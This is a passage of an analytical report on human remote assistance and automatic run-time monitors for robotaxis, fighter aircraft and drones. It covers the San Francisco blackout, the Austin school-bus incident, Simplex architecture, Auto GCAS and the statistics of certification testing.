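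A few agents can support many cars because cars normally need help independently of one another. But a blackout, a flood or a faulty software update can affect hundreds of cars at once. If half of Waymo's fleet, or 1,500 cars, requested help at the same moment, 70 agents spending 30 seconds on each request would take about 11 minutes to answer them all, and the average car would wait more than five minutes. If the same requests were spread evenly over an hour, each agent would be busy for only about 11 minutes of that hour.

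An emergency can also lengthen each interaction, because the agent is looking at an unfamiliar scene. At one minute per request, the queue would take 21 minutes to clear. An analyst who uses neglect and interaction times from ordinary days will therefore overestimate how many cars the staff can support in a crisis.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, then waited for the answer.

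According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's transport regulator, some traffic signals were out by noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and agents took longer to respond. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

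Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, emphasizes that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a backlog of requests delayed responses and added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

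San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) gave a harsher account, in which more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes and people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. First responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road.

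The 1,500 figure almost certainly counts stops, not cars. Waymo reported in its filing that only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That is nearly two stops per car over 11 hours, and the stops were not simultaneous. The two accounts are otherwise consistent. Waymo says the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of the stops, and the city's 63 retrievals would be just under 4 percent of 1,593.

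Even 1,593 is an uncertain measure of the harm. Waymo points out that the total may include stops for ordinary traffic and for other drivers' erratic behavior. It also includes retrievals of cars parked out of the way. But it leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, and one car blocking a fire engine can do more harm than a hundred stopped on quiet streets. Waymo at first refused to give the regulator any number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figures three weeks later.

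### Why did the queue form?

The published numbers make a staff shortage a less clear explanation than it first seems. If all 7,000 crossings had happened within one hour and each had required a 30-second check, the checks would have taken 3,500 minutes, enough to occupy 58 agents. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. The real load from these crossings must have been much lighter, because the cars requested checks only occasionally and made the crossings over a longer period.

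Something else must therefore have added to the delay. Some of the agents on duty were presumably serving other cities, and Waymo sends each request only to an agent with the right certification. Agents may also have needed much longer than 30 seconds to judge a dark, crowded intersection on video. Waymo's answer to the regulator doesn't include how many requests came in or how many agents were available that evening, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

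The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that the industry often has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle, and that this can make delays spiral. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Telling a car to proceed achieves nothing if another Waymo is in its way, and the blocked car may soon need help again. Remote agents would have to free the cars in the right order, which is hard if the system treats each request separately.

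Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports this, since Waymo knew about dark traffic signals five hours before the surge and did not suspend service until almost an hour after it began. But the software determined how often the cars requested confirmation and what they did while they waited. The fault seems to lie in the combination of software and management, since Waymo's managers had too little capacity for the demand that its engineers had created.

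The blackout also raises doubts about how the cars are classified. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, which should need no driver, whereas at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. Smith argues that Level 3 is arguably the better label if a car pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, while it waits for remote assistance. This matters for safety approval because a Level 4 label suggests that the case for approval need not rely on an operator, even though a car that can't clear an intersection until somebody answers does depend on one.

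Waymo would dispute that. It told the Senate that its software resolves most requests before an agent replies and can often proceed without advice. Both descriptions can be true, because Waymo uses "request" both for optional queries, where the car carries on if nobody answers, and for those that hold the car in place until somebody does. Only the second kind creates a queue of stationary cars, so an analyst estimating fan-out should count the two kinds separately.

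### More staff or fewer requests?

Returning to the illustrative case of 1,500 simultaneous requests, a company can shorten the queue in several ways.

| Change | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|
| None (70 agents, 30 seconds each) | 10.7 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 5.4 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 5.4 minutes |
| Four-fifths of the requests eliminated | 2.1 minutes |

The company would need 350 agents on duty to reach 2.1 minutes by hiring alone, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing requests is much cheaper, and Waymo has mainly taken this approach. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context at dark signals so they request fewer confirmations. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

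This is a sensible response to blackouts, but it removes a human check from some crossings. The loss of protection depends on how often agents stopped a car that would otherwise have gone ahead. If they approved practically every crossing, the check mostly caused delay, but the software now has to avoid by itself any dangerous crossings they would have stopped. Waymo says its cars correctly recognized inactive signals in the vast majority of situations that day, but it doesn't say how often agents overruled them.

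A company can also answer the most urgent requests first. In an 11-minute queue with no priorities, a car blocking an ambulance would wait more than five minutes on average. If its request went to the front, an agent could deal with it in about half a minute, with no extra staff and almost no added delay for the other cars. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems. Such a system needs to identify which cars are blocking someone, and the fire department may have to provide that information.

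None of these measures would help if the power cut also took down the mobile network, a possibility Smith raises, because every car would lose assistance at once. In San Francisco, most of the Waymo cars evidently stayed connected well enough to get going again, so the blackout tested overload rather than complete isolation.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks after the blackout, an agent responded to a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, but gave the wrong answer. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus was stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The Waymo, which had nobody inside, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

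The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent replied "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo moved.

The software behaved correctly until a human agent gave it the wrong answer. Errors like this count toward h, the term in the accident formula for harm caused by operators' interventions. But one wrong answer doesn't show that asking was a mistake. Suppose the software is unsure about 1,000 stopped school buses and would wrongly pass 50 of them by itself. If agents wrongly tell it to pass 10, then asking them prevents 40 violations overall, even though some of those 10 would not have happened without the agents. Nobody outside Waymo knows the real numbers. The Austin school district has reported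 several other cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, including one two days later, and the NTSB is still investigating.

The Austin incident also shows a limit to companies' assurances about bad advice. All seven companies in a Senate inquiry said their software would ignore dangerous suggestions. That is plausible when the software can check a suggestion against its own sensors. If an agent proposes a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can wait, and Waymo has published a video of one doing so. But the car in Austin had requested the same information it needed to reject a wrong answer.

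Designers could allow for this by considering the consequences of each wrong answer. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept the car waiting until the bus left. A company might therefore require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. This would double the staff time for such questions, and it would help less if both agents saw the same unclear picture. It would also conflict with the pressure to keep interactions short so that each agent can support more cars.

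### What the companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven US companies about their remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that all seven refused to say how often staff intervene. It also compared the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent:

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case, where given |
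|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | |
| Nuro | 200 | |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | |
| Zoox | | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | |

Markey's office treats these differences as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. That is fair, but delays this short matter little when an agent is giving advice, and the office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Waiting for a free agent can take much longer. Each stoppage in San Francisco lasted at least two minutes, 480 times Waymo's typical network delay to its agents abroad. Markey also asked how long a car waits before a person begins to respond, and a good answer would have been more useful than the network figures.

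The office also criticized Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. Knowledge of American traffic rules matters for some questions, including those about school buses. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so that case isn't evidence against overseas staff. A slow connection is also unlikely to have caused the error, because the bus and the car were both stopped. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent said no.

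The companies gave several reasons for keeping their intervention rates secret. Waymo argued in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. It added that requests per mile have fallen over time. May Mobility said that its rate changes quickly as the technology improves, and that companies measure it too differently for a fair comparison. Motional gave no rate, but said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026.

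These objections have some merit. A cautious company whose cars request help with everything would look worse on a raw count than a reckless one whose cars never do. Motional's percentages have a similar weakness, since they show that the mix of problems has changed but not whether the total has fallen. But these are reasons to find a better measure rather than publish nothing. Without revealing how their software works, companies could report how often a car has to wait for a person per 1,000 miles, how long the longest 1 percent of those waits last, and how often agents are wrong.

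*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar set of measures two months before the blackout. The report, written for MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, drew on visits to the industry's operations centers. Its ten suggested metrics include the response time for stopped vehicles, disruptions to emergency responders, and collisions involving remote assistance. It recommends that companies treat remote assistance as critical to safety until they have enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks, and that they adjust staffing ratios as conditions change.

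The MITRE approach is the opposite of what most of the companies told Markey, which was that remote staff are helpful but safety doesn't depend on them. The companies may be right about a truck that can always pull off the freeway by itself, but the MITRE approach is more prudent for a car that waits in an intersection, because the people at risk include patients in ambulances it blocks.

### Rules for remote staff

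Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance when it published its report. On March 31, 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill to set standards for remote workers' location, qualifications and connection delays. The bill would also require companies to report on their operations. The reporting requirement would probably help most, because lawmakers can't set a sensible staffing rule without knowing how often cars need human help.

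States have focused on emergencies. California's AB 1777 covers how robotaxi companies communicate with first responders and keep their cars away from emergency scenes. After robotaxis blocked first responders in Texas, the state announced rules in June 2026 that require licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

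An emergency plan still needs people who are free to carry it out. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that the surge in requests during the blackout had also delayed its answers on the hotline for first responders. City officials said the company took almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car or when it would have more capacity.

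## Can an automatic monitor take the operator's place?

An automatic monitor on board a vehicle needs no radio link, doesn't have to wait for an agent to become free, and can react in a fraction of a second. The 2015 working group proposed such monitors and called the approach run-time assurance. A monitor can do part of the operator's job very well, especially the tasks that need a fast reaction. But engineers have to define the danger in advance, and the vehicle needs a safe action to switch to.

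### How run-time assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a design with two controllers. The primary controller does the vehicle's normal work. It can be a neural network or even a person, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. The backup does something much simpler, such as braking, and engineers verify it thoroughly. Many times a second, a monitor goes through these steps:

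1. Read the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and the command the primary controller has just issued.
2. Predict where that command would take the vehicle.
3. Check whether the backup could still keep the vehicle within its safety limit from there.
4. If it could, let the command through. If not, give control to the backup.
5. Return control to the primary controller when the danger has passed.

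Engineers call this switching design the Simplex architecture. In another version, the monitor changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires, which makes control smoother but takes more computation.

The third step is the difficult one, because a vehicle can still be within its limit when it is too late to save it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed.

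With this design, the safety argument rests on the monitor and the backup. Engineers don't have to predict how the primary controller will fail, because any failure that takes the vehicle toward the limit triggers the same response. They can also update the primary software without repeating the safety proof, whereas a human operator may have to learn a new pattern of errors after each update. In return, they have to prove several things about the moment of switching:

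- From every state in which the monitor might hand over control, the backup can keep the vehicle within the limit.
- The primary controller can't push the vehicle out of those states between two checks, or during the time the switch takes.
- The backup brings the vehicle to a condition in which it can safely remain.
- Handing control back doesn't put the vehicle straight back in danger or make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

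These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model.

They also say that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. Suppose a backup fails once in 10,000 rescues. If the primary controller needs rescuing once every 1,000 hours, the vehicle will have an accident about once every 10 million hours. If it needs rescuing every hour, there will be an accident about once every 10,000 hours.

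### A stopping example

The simplest backup for a road vehicle is to brake. A vehicle braking at rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before stopping, plus the distance it covers before braking begins. At 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), braking at 5 m/s², the braking distance is 400/10 = 40 meters. The table compares a monitor that reacts in 0.3 seconds with a remote person who reacts in 3 seconds, on a dry road and on a slippery one where braking is half as strong.

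| | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, dry road | 6 m | 40 m | 46 m |
| Remote person, dry road | 60 m | 40 m | 100 m |
| Monitor, slippery road | 6 m | 80 m | 86 m |
| Remote person, slippery road | 60 m | 80 m | 140 m |

On the dry road, the monitor can let the primary controller drive until the car is 46 meters from an obstacle, plus a small allowance for the time between checks. A remote person could stop the car within the same 46 meters only if it were going no faster than about 11 meters per second (25 mph). Three seconds is also an optimistic response time for the person, since it assumes that somebody is already watching this car.

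The monitor's advantage depends on correctly estimating how well the car can brake. If engineers set it to act at 46 meters and the road is slippery, the car will still be moving at about 14 meters per second (32 mph) when it reaches the obstacle. They could set it to act at 86 meters, but on dry roads it would then brake for many obstacles that the primary controller was about to handle.

Engineers face this choice with most backups. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the design's practical value depends on how cautiously engineers estimate the set of states from which the backup can recover. It proposes analyzing several possible backups in advance, then working out the safe region during operation to suit the circumstances. A car, for example, might use one distance in the dry and another in the rain,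 provided it can detect which condition applies.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-documented success of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter aircraft from their pilots' mistakes. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a recorded voice warned of the altitude and then called "pull up," while the instructor shouted over the radio three times, but the student could not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in about three seconds at its earlier rate.

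Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this maneuver now and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It acts when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. The maneuver is always the same, which makes it easier for engineers to verify and for pilots to recognize.

The Air Force had already tried warning systems that relied on the pilot to respond. It added six to the F-16 over the years, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, according to an engineer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and some came so early that pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched them off.

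Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because its count is older. These are strong results, since flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Some of these pilots might have avoided a crash without the system, but there is little doubt that a pilot in the student's situation would have crashed.

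The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. That rescue rate (R) is far higher than six sets of warnings achieved, but it is an estimate, and we can't confirm it from the count of saves without also counting the crashes that happened while the system was on. Flight tests offer some support, since Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were a fair sample, the true failure rate would very probably be below 0.2 percent. They show that the maneuver works once it starts, but a rescue also requires the system to recognize the danger.

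### Avoiding false alarms

A system that can take control of an aircraft is also a new hazard, as MCAS was on the 737 MAX. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked doing no harm first among their requirements, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can interrupt an automatic recovery or turn the system off. The aircraft checks the equipment that supplies Auto GCAS with data, and blocks automatic recoveries if any of it has failed.

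To decide when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers settled on a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system intervenes only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a successful recovery, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the intervention doesn't count as a nuisance. The rule also leaves the pilot in charge for as long as possible, which is longer than any remote operator could wait and still save the aircraft.

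False alarms matter because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a fighter without its protection system would hit the ground once in 50,000 flight hours, and the system activates by mistake once in 5,000. Pilots would then experience ten false recoveries for every real one. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. If they flew with it off a tenth of the time, the share of crashes it prevented would fall from 98 percent to about 88 percent, and about six times as many crashes would happen. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the laboratory publishes a count of nuisance activations alongside its count of saves, so outsiders can't check how well the 1.5-second rule has worked in service.

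### Crashes it can't prevent

Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refueling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow. Pilots flying low on purpose can choose a setting with smaller safety margins. The system also does not detect other aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the government developed a separate system to prevent midair collisions.

Some aircraft didn't have it. On the night of December 8, 2020, an F-16 pilot became disoriented in cloud over Michigan and died when the aircraft dived into a forest. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), this F-16 had only an older function that warns pilots to pull up. It relied on a radar altimeter on the aircraft's belly, which can't measure the distance to the ground when the aircraft is steeply pitched or banked. The aircraft was outside the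 altimeter's working range throughout the fatal maneuver, so the function would not have warned the pilot.

Auto GCAS might not have been available to save this pilot, although the aircraft had enough height to recover at one point. It was at 7,500 feet in a 45-degree dive, and a hard pull-up would have used about 2,000 feet. But Auto GCAS needs precise navigation data and does not intervene when supporting equipment fails. That night the aircraft's satellite navigation had lost all its satellites, and the pilot had been trying to realign the other navigation system in flight.

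The system's record is therefore only limited evidence that automatic monitors can replace operators. The operator was the primary controller, and the system intervened when the operator failed. It was built mostly for human failures, such as unconsciousness and disorientation, which leave the aircraft and its sensors working. The ground is also mapped and does not move. A monitor for a self-driving car has to handle software failures that bad sensor data may have caused, and it has to do so among moving people and vehicles.

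Automatic rescue can also encourage the over-reliance seen in people who supervise automation. The Air Force Research Laboratory quotes a test pilot, Hamilton, who warned colleagues not to use Auto GCAS as "a crutch" and told them to fly as if it weren't there.

### Monitors for controllers that learn

Engineers are now trying the same arrangement around controllers trained by machine learning. The case for it is strong because they usually cannot prove that a complex neural network will behave safely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), one of several recent papers on the subject, argues that testing and verification before deployment will always leave a gap, because open environments can be expected to produce behavior that nobody anticipated. It proposes the Simplex architecture to cover that gap.

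*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) pairs two controllers for vehicles that follow a planned path: one trained by trial and error, which adapts well but is hard to verify, and a conventional one, which keeps the vehicle stable but performs less well. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) examines two systems that use deep learning and finds that engineers must design a new rule for switching between controllers for each system. Success with one machine is therefore only limited evidence for another.

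The mathematics is also harder for learned controllers. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), the monitor predicts the next state from a model of the vehicle's normal behavior. Some earlier methods also needed a Lyapunov function for the primary controller. This is a quantity, like energy, whose steady decline proves that a system will settle down, and it is hard to find for a learned controller. Methods that need a Lyapunov function only for the backup controller avoid this difficulty, which is a good reason to keep the backup simple.

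Tests like these can show that a monitor and backup work together on a particular machine. A regulator would also want to know how often the pair succeeds in conditions the experimenters did not choose. Auto GCAS remains the better evidence for that, because it has years of service on more than 600 aircraft.

### What a monitor can't see

A monitor can enforce only a limit that someone has stated precisely. Topcu and colleagues called the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. "Stay above the terrain" is easy to turn into numbers. "Don't drive past a school bus that is picking up children" is clear to people, but a monitor can't apply it without recognizing the bus and its signals, which is what the Waymo car in Austin was unsure about. If the monitor needs a neural network to recognize a bus, it is no longer the simple, verified component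 that the safety argument depends on.

The machine also has to detect when it is near the limit. In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its cars because they might fail to detect heavy smoke, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). A rule to keep out of smoke works only if the car can detect the smoke.

An automatic monitor is particularly weak when it shares sensors with the primary controller. Suppose one failure in ten comes from a faulty shared sensor and goes undetected, while the monitor and backup handle 99 percent of the rest. The overall R is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, so 109 of every 1,000 failures become accidents, compared with 10 if the monitor could detect them all. Improving the backup could prevent at most 9 of those 109 accidents, but giving the monitor a different sensor could prevent many more.

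Adding a second copy of the same software is not enough, because both copies have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. These differences should make shared failures less common, but some will remain, since thick fog can blind a camera and weaken a laser scanner at the same time.

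Engineers can also have a machine check its own condition. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, proposes giving the machine a model of how its parts should behave and a list of the assumptions behind its certification, so it can detect when it is leaving the conditions for which it was approved. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10, the machine can detect a problem. The paper acknowledges that it is often harder to notice a sensor that reports on time but gives false readings. The sensor that triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 failed this way.

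### When is it safe to stop?

Braking is useful as a backup only if the vehicle is safe once it has stopped. A warehouse robot or an elevator between floors usually is, but a car in a traffic lane may not be. For example, a car might stop just beyond a bend, where following drivers can see only 100 meters ahead. A driver approaching at 30 meters per second (67 mph) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 135 meters to stop, and would hit the stopped car at about 19 meters per second (42 mph).

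Stopping can also endanger people who aren't on the road. During the San Francisco blackout, stationary robotaxis delayed an ambulance and blocked firefighters. In July 2026, the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, Carrier Management reported. A monitor that checks only whether the car avoids a collision would count those stops as safe.

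Pulling onto the shoulder or driving on to a side street removes most of the danger to traffic, but it takes longer than stopping in the lane, and the car has to sense the road and steer throughout. A car with faulty cameras may not be able to do this. Designers may therefore need more than one fallback, with an immediate stop in the lane as the last resort for when the car can no longer drive at all.

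Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that they fly a safe circle instead, and that spacecraft move to an orbit that keeps them clear of others. A circling aircraft must still land before it runs out of fuel, but in a crewed aircraft, a person no longer has to land it. On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado. AIN (2026) reported that its Garmin Autoland system engaged automatically and landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, the first time the system had activated in service. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but chose to leave the system on. One landing is little evidence of reliability, but it does show that a machine can have a fallback much more complicated than stopping, if its makers are willing to build and certify one.

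A safe stop often creates work for a person later, such as deciding whether a stopped robotaxi can continue or going to fetch it. Where the limits are clear, run-time assurance can monitor the system and shut it off in the operator's place. It often leaves recovery to people, but they can at least do it without an imminent collision. If a monitor triggers stops too readily, it can overload the remote staff whose work it was meant to reduce.

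### Cars without steering wheels

Some regulators have stopped requiring controls that would let a person take over directly. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave Zoox permission to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, subject to state and local approval. The notice (NHTSA, 2026) exempts the cars from parts of eight federal safety standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windshield wipers, until July 31, 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars per year.

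NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). That proposal was still pending when Zoox got its exemption (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

To get the exemption, Zoox had to show that its car was at least as safe overall as one that met all the standards. That comparison mainly concerns equipment, such as whether a car needs wipers when no driver has to see through the windshield, and deals much less with how well the software drives. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately," but there was no federal performance standard for driving software to test it against. Morrison expected the first to be ready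 before the end of the Trump administration.

The agency is therefore collecting much of the evidence on driving after approval. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* summarizes the conditions. Zoox must send monthly reports on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the driving system disengaged. It must report crashes within set periods, with video, and disclose major software releases. The cars may not operate in bad weather. NHTSA can expand or withdraw permission as results come in, and can order the whole fleet to stop operating if it finds an imminent danger. (For cars in traffic, one hopes that such an order would let them park first.)

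Counting lane departures makes sense because deaths are too rare to be informative. If 2,500 cars each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover 125 million miles. Ordinary US traffic causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, with about a 22 percent chance of causing none. A year without deaths would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet was safer than ordinary traffic. Lane departures and near misses happen much more often, but they are useful only if they predict serious crashes.

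The exemption's safety argument still depends on people. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times and located in the United States. In an earlier letter that allowed Zoox to demonstrate its cars on public roads, NHTSA also noted that remote assistants would monitor the operation. People no longer have a steering wheel or brake pedal, but they still have to help the cars remotely, and this remote help failed in San Francisco when too many cars needed it at once. Requiring assistants to be "available" will do little in such an emergency unless NHTSA also checks how many cars they can help and how quickly.

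A draft bill in Congress, the BUILD 250 Act, would require fuller evidence for driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. The manufacturer would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The safety case would cover the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, how the vehicle detects that it is reaching the limits of those conditions, and how it gets to a "minimal risk condition," the industry's term for a safe stop or something equivalent. The last two correspond closely to the monitor and the backup in run-time assurance. But congressional efforts on self-driving vehicles have apparently stalled, according to Baker Donelson.

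### Drones out of sight

The FAA's Part 107, which governs most small commercial drones in the United States, requires that the operator or an observer be able to see the drone unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Highly automated drones would mostly fly themselves, and the staff responsible would supervise operations instead of flying by hand. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft met technical standards accepted by the FAA, and support the declaration with tests. The company operating the drones would be responsible for training, maintenance and the safety of its procedures, so less would depend on the skill of one pilot.

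European authorities usually begin with the particular flight. For most flights out of sight, the operator must assess how many people are below and what other aircraft may be nearby, commonly using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. Riskier flights require stronger evidence about the drone, the crew and the organization. The operator must also show that the drone will stay within a defined volume of air, even after any reasonably likely failure.

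This last requirement suits an automatic monitor well. The boundary is a set of coordinates, and a small drone about to cross it can often cut its motors and fall inside an area that planners have kept clear of people. The monitor needs a position source that doesn't fail along with the drone's main navigation, because it can't detect that the drone is about to leave without reliable position data.

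## Can the operator and the machine be certified together?

Automatic monitors often leave the last part of a recovery to people. An authority that counts on those people could test and approve them together with the machine, instead of assessing each separately. Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber point out in *To Certify or Qualify AI* (2025) that aircraft and pilots are currently approved in quite different ways. Engineers must test an aircraft in every environment where it may operate. Its certificate then needs no renewal as long as the owner maintains the aircraft and makes no major alteration. Examiners can test a pilot on only a sample of the endless situations that might arise, and they repeat the test every year because nobody can objectively tell whether a pilot has changed. A joint approval would have to account for changes in both the machine and the operator, since the software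 can be updated and the operator can lose practice.

### What a joint test measures

In a joint test, ordinary operators supervise the real machine, or a faithful simulator, while testers introduce failures. Four results matter most:

- **Detection rate.** This is the share of failures that operators notice. Testers should also count needless interventions.
- **Time to correct action.** The clock starts when the failure begins, even if no alarm sounds, and stops at the first action that helps. Testers can then compare the slowest responses with the time available, as nuclear regulators do.
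- **Workload.** Testers can ask operators to rate it, or give them a second task and see how much their performance on it suffers. An operator who copes with one failure but has no attention to spare may miss the next one.
- **Performance in unrehearsed failures.** Testers have to keep some failures out of the training. They can use each one only once per operator, because after that the operator has rehearsed it.

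The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds situational awareness, meaning whether people perceive what is happening, understand it, and can predict what will happen next. It also recommends measures that allow for stress and fatigue.

Testing the parts separately can miss problems that appear only in combination. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX missed one such problem because they left out the alarms.

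### How many trials are enough?

If operators miss a share p of failures, the chance that they miss none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

To support a rescue rate of 99 percent, testers therefore need about 300 trials without a miss. Each miss makes the test longer.

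| Misses observed | Trials needed to support 99 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A pair has to miss far fewer than one failure in 100 to pass reliably. If it misses one in 200, it has a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. Even a pair that misses one in 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

An authority that wants 99 percent for every type of failure needs about 300 trials of each, or 6,000 trials for 20 types. If it only wants 99 percent overall, 300 trials spread across the types are enough, but the mix of failures in the test has to match the mix in service, which testers seldom know in advance.

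Realistic trials are also slow, because failures must be rare enough for the operator to get bored. With one failure per four-hour shift, 6,000 trials would take 24,000 hours.

The trials must also be independent. If 30 crews each face ten failures, the results give less information than 300 independent trials, because a crew that misses one failure is more likely to miss others. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same crew, they give about as much information as 107 independent trials (300 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.2). This raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 1 percent to about 2.8 percent.

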